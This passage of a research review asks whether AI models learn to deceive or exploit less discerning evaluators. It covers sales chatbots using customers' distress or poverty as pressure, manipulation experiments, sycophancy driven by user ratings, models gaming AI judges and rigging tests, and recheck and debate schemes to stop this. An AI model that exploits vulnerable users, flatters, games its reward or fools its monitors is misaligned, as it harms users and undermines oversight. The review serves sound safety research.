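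Expertise is closer to discernment than age is, and models estimate it unreliably too. In *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), models gave inconsistent estimates of how much a user knew about a particular question. Some methods looked consistent mainly because the model often gave no estimate, in one case answering "unknown" 94% of the time. Any model would struggle to infer expertise from a question, because anyone can paste in one full of jargon. The paper therefore proposes that assistants ask users about their expertise. That could make explanations more useful, but it would also give the model the information it needs to target less discerning people.

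Poor guesses about people would limit a strategic model more than a model acting on trained habits. The model with trained habits can respond to a cue, such as the red armband in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, without identifying the trait that the cue indicates.

### An assistant with a hidden sales goal

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service chatbots that had a reason to mislead people, because the business deploying them set a sales goal in instructions hidden from the customer. In one example, an airline customer with very little money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

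The researchers wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 areas such as health, housing and travel. They asked each model for its recommendation 20 times and kept the decision only if the model clearly preferred one option. They then made the other option the operator's goal, so an increase in recommendations for it had to come from the instruction.

Each customer disclosed one circumstance: being too anxious to think clearly, being severely short of money, not understanding the subject, or having nobody to talk to. In a matched message, the customer said the opposite, for instance that money was not an issue. Fifteen models wrote 619,600 replies in total. Two AI judges decided whether each reply pushed the goal and whether it exploited the disclosure. A reply counted as exploiting the disclosure if it used the customer's circumstance as a reason or as pressure to take the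 option, decide immediately or stop asking others. Sympathy alone didn't count.

The nine open models steered customers towards the second option in 14% of replies when they had no goal, and in 54% when their instructions openly stated one. The three Gemini models followed the goal in 87–91% of replies, while GPT-6.1-sol did so in 2%.

Jiang and colleagues measure targeting as a difference between two differences:

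targeting = (exploitation of vulnerable customers with the goal − without it) − (exploitation of matched customers with the goal − without it).

Suppose a goal raises exploitation from 5% to 25% among customers who are short of money, and from 3% to 13% among those who aren't. The increases are 20 and 10 points, so targeting, the difference between them, is 10 points. Subtracting the second increase removes any general effect of having something to sell.

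The table gives the results in percentage points. When the model was given the hidden goal, it was also told to sound like a neutral adviser. In the points condition, the model was told it would get 100 points whenever the customer chose the goal, and was asked to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared.

| What the customer disclosed | Open models, stated goal | Open models, hidden goal | Open models, points | Closed models, stated goal |
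|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 | +0.4 | +11.6 | +8.7 |
| Shortage of money | +10.4 | +10.2 | +15.8 | +9.0 |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 | −0.7 | −8.4 | −6.8 |
| Nobody to talk to | 0.0 | −2.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money trouble to push the goal. Two of the three exceptions were GPT models. GPT-6.1-sol hardly pushed the goal, so it had little opportunity to target anyone. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies, but exploited customers who were short of money 6.7 points less than those who weren't. When its goal was to sell seat selection for $120, it advised a customer with very little money not to pay.

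The progress from one GPT model to the next isn't a general trend. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the study, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 points for money. In one reply, it told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home.

### Why admitting ignorance lowered exploitation

Customers who say they don't understand a subject are the closest in this study to evaluators with low discernment. The negative result for them at most suggests that models protect the ignorant, because a reply counts as exploitation only if it uses the disclosure as leverage. The judges recorded pressure but did not record whether each claim was true, so an assistant could tell ignorant customers more falsehoods without raising the score, as long as it didn't mention their ignorance.

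Customers who claim to understand a subject can also be vulnerable, because an assistant can flatter their expertise, as con artists do in the "expert snare". Jiang and colleagues found that flattery was among the main tactics used when people disclosed how much they knew. If an assistant flattered confident customers more than others, the targeting score would be negative.

Existing tests also have difficulty catching omitted drawbacks. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all test for fabricated claims, but only 18% test for omissions. An assistant that mentioned a plan's drawbacks only to people likely to know about them would pass most of these tests.

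The effects of distress and money trouble depended on the assistant's goal. When the goal was to sell a more expensive or faster option, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points and money trouble raised it by 5.7. When the goal was to get the customer to skip a protection, such as an inspection of a used car, distress raised it by only 1.7 points and money trouble by 12.7. It is easier to persuade a poor customer to skip a precaution than to buy an upgrade. One assistant told a waiter who was short of money that the last six days of his antibiotics were "mostly just an expensive precaution".

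The models adapted their arguments to the customer, which is different from picking out the customers who are easiest to fool. Gemini models that pushed the goal in about nine out of ten replies did so with nearly everyone.

### A goal from the operator or from training

In all these conversations, an operator's instruction supplied the goal. The study therefore shows that many models will use a customer's hardship as a sales argument when a business gives them something to sell. It doesn't show that training on approval gave any of them the same goal. Instructions strongly affect other kinds of deception too. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that goals in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour, which included giving auditors falsified measurements.

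The model targeted distress and money trouble more when the prompt promised 100 points, which is the closest the study comes to a reward. But the same instruction asked the model to think about the customer's fears, so either part could explain the increase. The points also existed only in the prompt and had no effect on the model's later training.

The results are better evidence of how well a check would work. AI judges without special training identified exploitative pushes with an average accuracy of at most 62%, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on examples reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when they also read the customer's message. To show why the message matters, the researchers replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite. When this changed whether the reply was exploitative or acceptable, a detector that read only the reply could do no better than chance.

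Even the best detectors missed more exploitation of vulnerable customers than of matched customers who were not vulnerable. With the open models, they missed 15–29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers and 8–16% of those aimed at the others. The gap may arise because sympathetic and manipulative sentences about debt use much the same words. An AI judge with the same weakness would be least discerning in the conversations where the customer most needed protection.

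Jiang and colleagues studied single replies to invented customers who had only two options, and the goal they set always conflicted with the model's own recommendation. They measured only what the assistants wrote, so the study doesn't show whether real customers would have taken the advice.

### Whether manipulation changes people's minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 human participants in Britain, the United States and India. About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side of a choice. The rest chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting an investment, a food supplement or a position on public policy. The researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, with half of these participants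 and to avoid deception with the other half.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the instructions asked for one. Without that request, 8.8% still did, so a persuasive goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging other groups.

More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. On policy, both versions of the model generally persuaded people more often than the cards did, and didn't differ significantly from each other. On investments, the manipulative version was better than the other at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to stake their bonus. Supplements were the only topic on which it reversed more opinions than the other version. Across conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with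 less persuasion, and disparaging other groups was associated with more.

A model trained to persuade would have to learn which techniques work, and might learn that different techniques work on different people. Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between countries. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An assistant can often tell where a user lives. However, the researchers adapted the tasks to each country, so differences between the participants may not explain the whole gap. The study's main results also aren't broken down by individual traits, so they don't show whether the least discerning people were the easiest to influence.

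People's choices also differ from their ratings, and training usually rewards the ratings. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others (2026) in which an AI adviser with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated it as helpful. A developer who trained on those ratings would have had little warning that the advice was bad.

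### Whether models reason about who is judging

Everything described so far could result from learned habits. A model that deliberately sought out weak evaluators would also need to consider who was judging it. OpenAI found that in some scenarios, models' reasoning about being judged had become so elaborate by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning that researchers struggled to tell whether the models thought they were in training or in a test.

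Such reasoning can be mistaken. A model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience, when the intended behaviour is to refuse a dangerous instruction. A model could also misjudge which evaluators are credulous, particularly if it is as bad at judging expertise as the tests of untrained guessing suggest.

A LessWrong forum post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, says there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of its effect on future checkpoints, which are later stages of the same model, and that they sometimes describe these as future versions of themselves. A model that reasoned this way would have a motive to influence its evaluators beyond winning approval for one answer. It could use that influence to protect its goals, whether good or bad.

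Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a model that exploits small flaws in its reward can learn a more general strategy of treating the evaluator as something to game, separate from the task. If so, the strategy might carry over to evaluators absent from its training. But a model can learn that evaluators in general are exploitable without learning to tell which ones are least discerning.

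### A test with two evaluators

No published study appears to show a model choosing to deceive the weaker of two evaluators without being instructed or specially trained to do so. The closest is Akpinar and colleagues' comparison of credulous and sceptical users, but it used questions on which the model would usually have gained nothing from deception.

A better test would use tasks that the model can't complete, such as the bug it can't fix. Researchers would tell the model either that its evaluator runs every program or that its evaluator reads only the summary, then count how often it falsely claimed success. They would also need a condition with no information about the evaluator, to tell whether the model had become more deceptive with the weak evaluator or more honest with the strong one.

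Another condition could describe an expert who runs every program but approves nearly everything. If the model bluffed this expert too, it would be responding to leniency rather than poor discernment. If the model bluffed a strong evaluator 5% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time, researchers would need only about 430 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

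Such a difference would not by itself be evidence of strategic deception. Shi and colleagues describe four methods of looking for strategic deception: changing the incentive to deceive, inspecting the model's written reasoning, comparing its stated intentions with its actions, and examining its internal representations.

Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a model that sees two evaluators described side by side might recognise the experiment and be honest with both. Researchers could make the test less obvious by putting the same information in ordinary work messages. For example, one colleague could mention running the code, while another asks only for a sentence to forward to a manager.

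## Sycophancy and user feedback in deployed assistants

Millions of users rate assistants' answers, and companies train models on some of those ratings. The best-documented side effect is sycophancy. This would become targeted exploitation only if some users rewarded flattery more than others did and the assistant flattered those users more.

### How much people prefer a flattering answer

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Every post had a verdict against the poster, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

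The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined being in a conflict where forum readers had found them at fault, while 800 discussed a real conflict of their own in a live chat. Those who received flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9–15% higher than other participants rated theirs, and said they were more likely to return to the same adviser.

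These experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, so part of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included a more ordinary comparison. About 400 people discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82% of the time, the default version 60%, and the most sycophantic version 9%.

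Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the studies could have missed a small benefit from extra flattery. If the pattern holds, a model that is already agreeable has little to gain by flattering selected users even more.

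A large minority of users prefers a chatbot that isn't sycophantic. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

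### Whether some people reward flattery more

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of flattery on ratings did not differ significantly with participants' demographics, personality, attitudes to AI or experience with it. Gender, agreeableness and use of AI were related to ratings in general, but rating every reply more highly doesn't reward flattery more than candour.

This result counts only weakly against targeting people by such traits. In the live chats, flattery raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.66. The standard error of that average effect is therefore about 0.10. For a trait that divides participants into two equal groups, the difference between the groups' effects has a standard error of about 0.20. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 points, which is larger than the average effect. If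 flattery had raised ratings by 0.7 points in one group and 0.2 in the other, the researchers could well have missed the difference. They also didn't measure how well participants spot errors, the trait that matters most here.

Some characteristics changed how much flattery affected people's judgment. In one experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, making them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. In another, it did more to convince people with positive attitudes to AI that they were right. Neither group rewarded flattery detectably more than other people. A model trained on these ratings would therefore have no clear incentive to single out the people flattery misled most.

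Older human preference datasets show larger differences. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They distinguished appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from agreement with claims that needed correcting. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

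| Dataset and who chose | All comparisons | User made an invalid moral claim | Low stakes → high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 → +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 → +16.3 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 → +1.8 |

The website's visitors judged answers to their own questions, and they favoured agreement most where it was least appropriate. Paid crowdworkers showed this tendency much less. The difference fits the earlier argument that users are a riskier source of reward than paid raters, although the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

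Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a stronger preference for agreement in conversations where the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. This unwillingness is the closest thing in these data to a cue a model could use to identify less discerning users, because it shows in the user's own words. However, a person who dislikes contradiction may still be good at spotting mistakes.

AI judges can reward flattery too. The same researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, and trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either stressed or played down those values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the instructions that stressed the values. Such a judge pushes the model towards flattering everyone, because the reward depends on the grading instructions,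 not any user's reaction.

### Adjusting to the person

Whether an assistant flatters some users more than others depends partly on the information it has about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 American college students and a chatbot for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. The students averaged 90 queries each, about anything they would normally ask.

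The researchers then had two models explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, once with a student's conversation history and once without. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views. The history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations matched that student's views more closely than when it could infer nothing. The difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

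Agreement in personal advice followed a different pattern. Jain and colleagues gave five models ten conflicts in which forum readers had blamed the person asking. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what a student had revealed in earlier chats, made Gemini 2.5 Pro about 45 percentage points more likely to reply without suggesting any fault. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, while GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly. The student's gender and politics had no significant effect on these increases, nor did how accurately the model had guessed the student's personality. Even unrelated, computer-generated conversations increased agreement in three models, by 5 to 15 points.

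Some of this extra agreement therefore has little to do with who the user is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same when they tested 14 models. A matching user profile placed just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average, but a conversation with a different person also raised it. Long analytical text slightly reduced it, so length alone wasn't the cause.

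The political result is a real case of a model adjusting to the person, but not of it singling out credulous people. If two conservative users asked about a tax policy and only one of them looked up every statistic, an assistant that mirrors its users would give both the same slanted account, while a selective assistant would slant it only for the user who doesn't check. Jain and colleagues measured the students' political views but not how easily errors got past them, so they couldn't compare these two kinds of user. An explanation can also match someone's politics without containing anything false.

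The study does show that one condition for targeting can be met, since a model can learn something relevant about a person from everyday requests and change its answers accordingly, without an instruction to flatter anyone. For the same process to target credulous users, their conversations would have to reveal their credulity as clearly as these conversations revealed politics, and their ratings would have to reward the model for treating them differently.

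### The GPT-4o update

In the best-known case of user feedback affecting a product, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

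In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the new thumbs ratings had helped weaken the main reward signal. It reported no experiment that isolated the ratings, so the episode is evidence that user feedback probably contributed, but not that feedback alone would have produced the same behaviour.

OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. The company tested the new version on a small group of users and judged it partly by their thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal the update had added to training. These users liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. It later said this was the wrong decision.

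The behaviour OpenAI describes looks like pooled exploitation. The company gave its 500 million weekly users a single default personality, and even its own testers noticed a change. If the model had learned to flatter only people who seemed easily pleased, the testers might have noticed nothing, and the user trial would still have gone well. But OpenAI published no breakdown of the behaviour by type of user, so some people may have received more flattery than others.

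### Training on heart reactions

The Meta experiment described earlier shows cause and effect more clearly, because Han and colleagues trained versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight placed on predicted heart reactions. The version with the largest weight learned to say "bye" more often, sometimes at absurd moments. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with another farewell.

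Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. However, the farewells probably contributed little to the 28% increase in hearts. In a million replies, the chatbot said "bye" in about 20,800 more of them than the baseline did, and received about 280 more hearts. The usual rate was one heart per thousand messages, so if a farewell doubled that rate, the extra farewells would have brought only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts.

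Most of the gain in reward must have come from something other than the farewells, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers also noticed. A developer who removed the farewells, the most visible symptom of training on feedback, would therefore have left most of the incentive in place.

A version with a third of the weight received 9.7% more hearts, and the researchers saw no repetitive farewells. Its helpfulness score fell by about 4%, compared with 16% for the more strongly optimised version. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart after a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data hardly helped.

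Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward for a warm tone therefore depended on the kind of conversation, which the model can detect. That could train it to be warmer with people who seek companionship, some of whom may be lonely or distressed. Han and colleagues report the results by type of use rather than by user, so it's unclear whether vulnerable people accounted for the increase.

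In experiments on small open models, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings from a single ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone, and that the number of such ratings mattered more than their share. The effect was weaker in open-ended answers. Williams's team similarly argues that the number of gullible users matters more than their proportion. But a person who deliberately pushes a model in one direction gives more consistent feedback than credulous users who approve of many different flaws. When feedback spreads this way, careful users also receive the behaviour that other people rewarded, which is the opposite of targeting.

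### Vulnerable users in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated whether each conversation could lead the user to believe something false, hand over moral judgments or act against their own values. It also rated how vulnerable the user seemed, for example because of a mental health crisis or isolation.

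Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The rate of moderate or severe potential for harm rose steadily with the user's vulnerability. Among conversations with that potential, signs that the harm had occurred also became more common as vulnerability increased.

Claude risked distorting users' beliefs mainly by validating what they already thought. In some conversations it confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users usually sought this validation and built on it, and Claude seldom invented claims outright.

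Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and the pattern held across subjects. Ratings were also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when a user had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, which users often regretted. Users therefore seem to penalise harm mainly when they notice it.

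These ratings don't translate directly into training. Sharma and colleagues used a standard reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. Choosing from more answers didn't substantially change the share of harmful replies. A reward model like this wouldn't push Claude strongly towards such behaviour, but it wouldn't remove it either.

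Signs of vulnerability became more common in the rated conversations during 2025. One possible reason is that better models give people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations make up more of the feedback. In that case, vulnerable users could gain influence over training even if their share of all users stayed the same. The researchers can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as people becoming more willing to confide in an assistant.

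*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. It found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. However, the study included only people who had reported harm and had no comparison group, so the same chatbots may have flattered thousands of other people just as much without these consequences.

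### Selective models and uniform ones

Sharma and colleagues found more harm among more vulnerable people. A model that targeted vulnerable users would produce this pattern, but a model that behaved the same way with everyone would too.

One reason is that people bring different subjects to an assistant. About 8% of the conversations about relationships had a moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. Suppose the rates are 8% and 1% for every user. If 70% of vulnerable users' conversations are about relationships and the rest are about software, their overall rate is 5.9%. If only 10% of other users' conversations are about relationships, their rate is 1.7%. The vulnerable users' rate is more than three times as high, even though the model treats everyone the same.

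People may also ask different things about the same subject. An assistant that agrees with most claims will do more harm to someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them than to someone choosing a birthday present. Even a model that was more careful with vulnerable people could show the same pattern. If they asked it to confirm a delusion ten times as often as others did, and it was half as likely to agree each time, they would still receive five times as many confirmations.

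The association may be stronger because the same AI model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for harm from the same transcript, so an alarming conversation could raise both ratings. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since an assistant that confirms someone's fears of persecution can leave that person more distressed. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't check how the user had been beforehand.

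Sharma and colleagues' thumbs ratings have a similar gap, because they don't show how a user would have rated a different answer. To know whether feedback rewards a model for choosing whom to flatter, a developer would need to compare how vulnerable users rate flattering and candid answers to the same question, and then do the same for other users.

A developer could separate these explanations by giving the model real user questions again with the signs of vulnerability removed, much as researchers varied what invented customers disclosed to a sales assistant. If the answers became more candid, the model was responding to those signs. Repeating the test on versions of the model from before and after training on user ratings would show whether that training had caused the difference.

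## Rating schemes that reduce the reward for deception

If credulous evaluators give a model an incentive to deceive, developers should be able to weaken that incentive by changing how they turn those evaluators' verdicts into reward. They can hide from the model who will judge an answer, combine several judgments, or have a stronger evaluator recheck some of them.

Hiding information about raters from a model makes it harder to target the least discerning ones, but the model may still deceive. In the emotional-support experiment by Zhang and colleagues, hiding users' goals from the chatbot led it to flatter everyone, because users seeking validation still rewarded flattery with their ratings. To reduce the incentive to deceive, a developer has to change how flawed answers are rewarded.

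### Combining the verdicts of A, B and C

Suppose careful A, trusting B and inattentive C all judge the same output, and their errors are independent. A flawed output gets past all three with probability 0.31 × 0.62 × 0.44, or about 8%. The last two columns of the table are for the earlier example of the bug that the model can't fix, where each rater approves an honest admission 40% of the time.

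| Rule | Approves flawed outputs | Approves sound outputs | Approves admissions | Gain from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater chosen at random | 46% | 72% | 40% | +6 points |
| Majority of the three | 43% | 82% | 35% | +8 points |
| All three must approve | 8% | 35% | 6% | +2 points |

Requiring unanimity mostly makes the panel stricter. Its d′ is about 1.0, the same as A's alone and slightly below the majority's 1.1. Unanimity would cut the acceptance rate for unsound work to 8%, but it would also reject two-thirds of the sound work.

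All three rules still reward bluffing. The majority vote rewards it most, because voting magnifies small differences between approval rates when both are near 50%. With A as the only judge, bluffing would lose nine points, so in this example the panel is a worse check on bluffing than its best member alone.

### Flaws that the whole panel misses

These figures also depend on the raters making independent mistakes. Suppose a fifth of flawed outputs contain an error that none of the three raters notices, so all three approve them, while each rater's overall rate of wrongful approval stays the same. The unanimous panel then passes 22% of flawed outputs instead of 8%. Training would make this worse. If the model learned to make only errors that all three raters miss, all its flawed outputs would pass under every rule in the table.

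AI judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

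n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more judges of this kind could never raise n above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Ambiguous questions don't explain these shared errors, because n was still only 2.7 on questions where at least 80% of people had agreed.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

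Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent, with n between 4.0 and 5.8. But the estimate comes from drawing ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each question, so it can't measure errors shared by a particular team of raters, such as people who trained together or work the same tiring shift.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested training a model against such a panel. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and the reward was the probability that an AI judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The judge was the model itself, and it didn't see the right answer. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to fill its solutions with phrases such as "the only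 logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

They then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found templates that most of the judges endorsed, not just one that was easily fooled, so replacing the weakest judge might not have prevented the collapse.

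### Discarding answers on which judges disagree

Disagreement among raters can be useful if the developer withholds reward when it occurs, instead of settling it by vote. Suppose A, B and C's verdicts count only when all three agree, whether to approve or reject. The panel then approves 36% of the remaining flawed outputs and 96% of the remaining sound ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1, twice A's. But with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, the developer discards 70% of the judgments.

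In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tried a milder version with two AI judges that rated answers to medical questions against a checklist. If the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the researchers gave the answer the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so that it had no effect on training. This applied to about 5% of answers.

| Judges used in training | Score on a medical benchmark |
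|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of these two | 0.307 |
| Average, with disagreements discarded | 0.347 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| The same, with disagreements discarded | 0.364 |

Discarding disagreements improved results for both pairs of judges. Without discarding, combining the judges gave worse results than using the better judge alone. The improvement depended on the threshold for discarding. In a test on 1,000 questions, the score was 0.314 without any discarding and 0.330 with the chosen threshold, but below 0.314 with each of the three other thresholds. On science questions, the method's small advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

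The main danger is that the method may discard answers that only one judge rated correctly. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that it could remove cases where only one judge notices a safety problem. In the three-rater example, A alone objects to 19% of flawed outputs. Discarding these is still better than letting B and C outvote A, which would reward the flaw, but it doesn't help with flaws that all the judges miss.

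### How often a stronger evaluator must recheck

A stronger evaluator can catch flaws that the whole panel misses, but is usually too expensive to judge everything. Suppose such an evaluator rechecks a share p of approvals and recognises every bluff among them. An approved answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, while a bluff that the recheck exposes earns −L. If the original evaluator approves a bluff with probability a and an honest admission with probability h, then bluffing earns

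a × [(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L)] = a × [1 − p(1 + L)].

Honest admissions survive the recheck and still earn h. Bluffing therefore stops paying when

p > (1 − h/a) / (1 + L).

The table applies this condition with h at 40%.

| Who judges the bluff | Approves bluff | Rechecks needed if L = 0 | If L = 1 | If L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting B, whom the model can identify | 62% | 35% | 18% | 6% |
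| Inattentive C, whom the model can identify | 44% | 9% | 5% | 1.5% |
| A pool of 60% A's and 40% B's, with no cue | 43% | 7% | 4% | 1.2% |

Rechecking just enough approvals to protect the pool would not protect B if the model can identify B, since B's approvals need almost five times as many rechecks. The recheck rate therefore has to be high enough in every group the model can recognise, not only on average. Mistakes by the stronger evaluator raise the required rate further. If it catches only 69% of the bluffs it sees, the required rate for B rises from 35% to 51%, and if it sometimes punishes honest admissions, h falls as well.

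Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested rechecking on a model that wrote programs. A weak check ran either the problem's own tests or a test function the model supplied, so the model could rig the result. The stronger evaluator ran the full set of real tests. Training started from a version of the model that already cheated in 24% of its answers.

Rechecking a random third of approvals failed to stop the cheating, even with a penalty as large as the reward for passing (L = 1). In the last ten of 40 training steps, the model cheated in 36–56% of its answers, compared with 53% without rechecks. The condition above may explain this. A rigged test always passes, so a is 1, and h is close to 0 on problems the model can rarely solve honestly. Rechecks would then have to cover more than half of the approvals to deter cheating.

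Rechecking a third of approvals cut cheating almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs when the rechecks went first to the problems on which the fewest answers had passed. Those are the problems where an accepted trick has the largest effect on the model. Approvals fell along with cheating, so this method used only about half as many rechecks in total as random selection. Rechecking 20% of approvals this way was also enough in both runs at that rate, but rechecking 10% left cheating at 40% and 45%.

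The penalty mattered as much as the choice of problems. Li and colleagues compared methods that rechecked the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step. Cheating late in training remained at 46% when detected cheats received the same reward as failed answers. It fell to 0.04% when their reward was set as far below that of a failed answer as a pass was above it. If all the passing answers to a problem are cheats and the recheck reduces them to ordinary failures, every answer has the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

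In a second environment, training with these selective rechecks took 28% as many rechecks as checking every approval again, and the model's final accuracy was within about two points of what full rechecking achieved. However, the stronger evaluator was a reliable program that cost little to run. An expert who rechecks a legal memo costs far more and may miss some kinds of error, and training would then push the model towards those errors.

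Rentschler and Roberts needed far fewer checks. When they showed the judge the true answer in just 1% of evaluations, accuracy declined only slightly in long training. They think the known answers anchored the judge's standard of correctness, which is plausible because the judge and the model being trained were the same network. The form of the reward may also have helped. It was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", which has no lower limit, so a judge that is almost certain an answer is wrong can impose a penalty many times larger than the usual differences in reward. Under the condition above, rare checks are enough when L is large.

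### Giving a weak judge an opponent's criticism

A developer can give a weak judge better information instead of replacing it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's.

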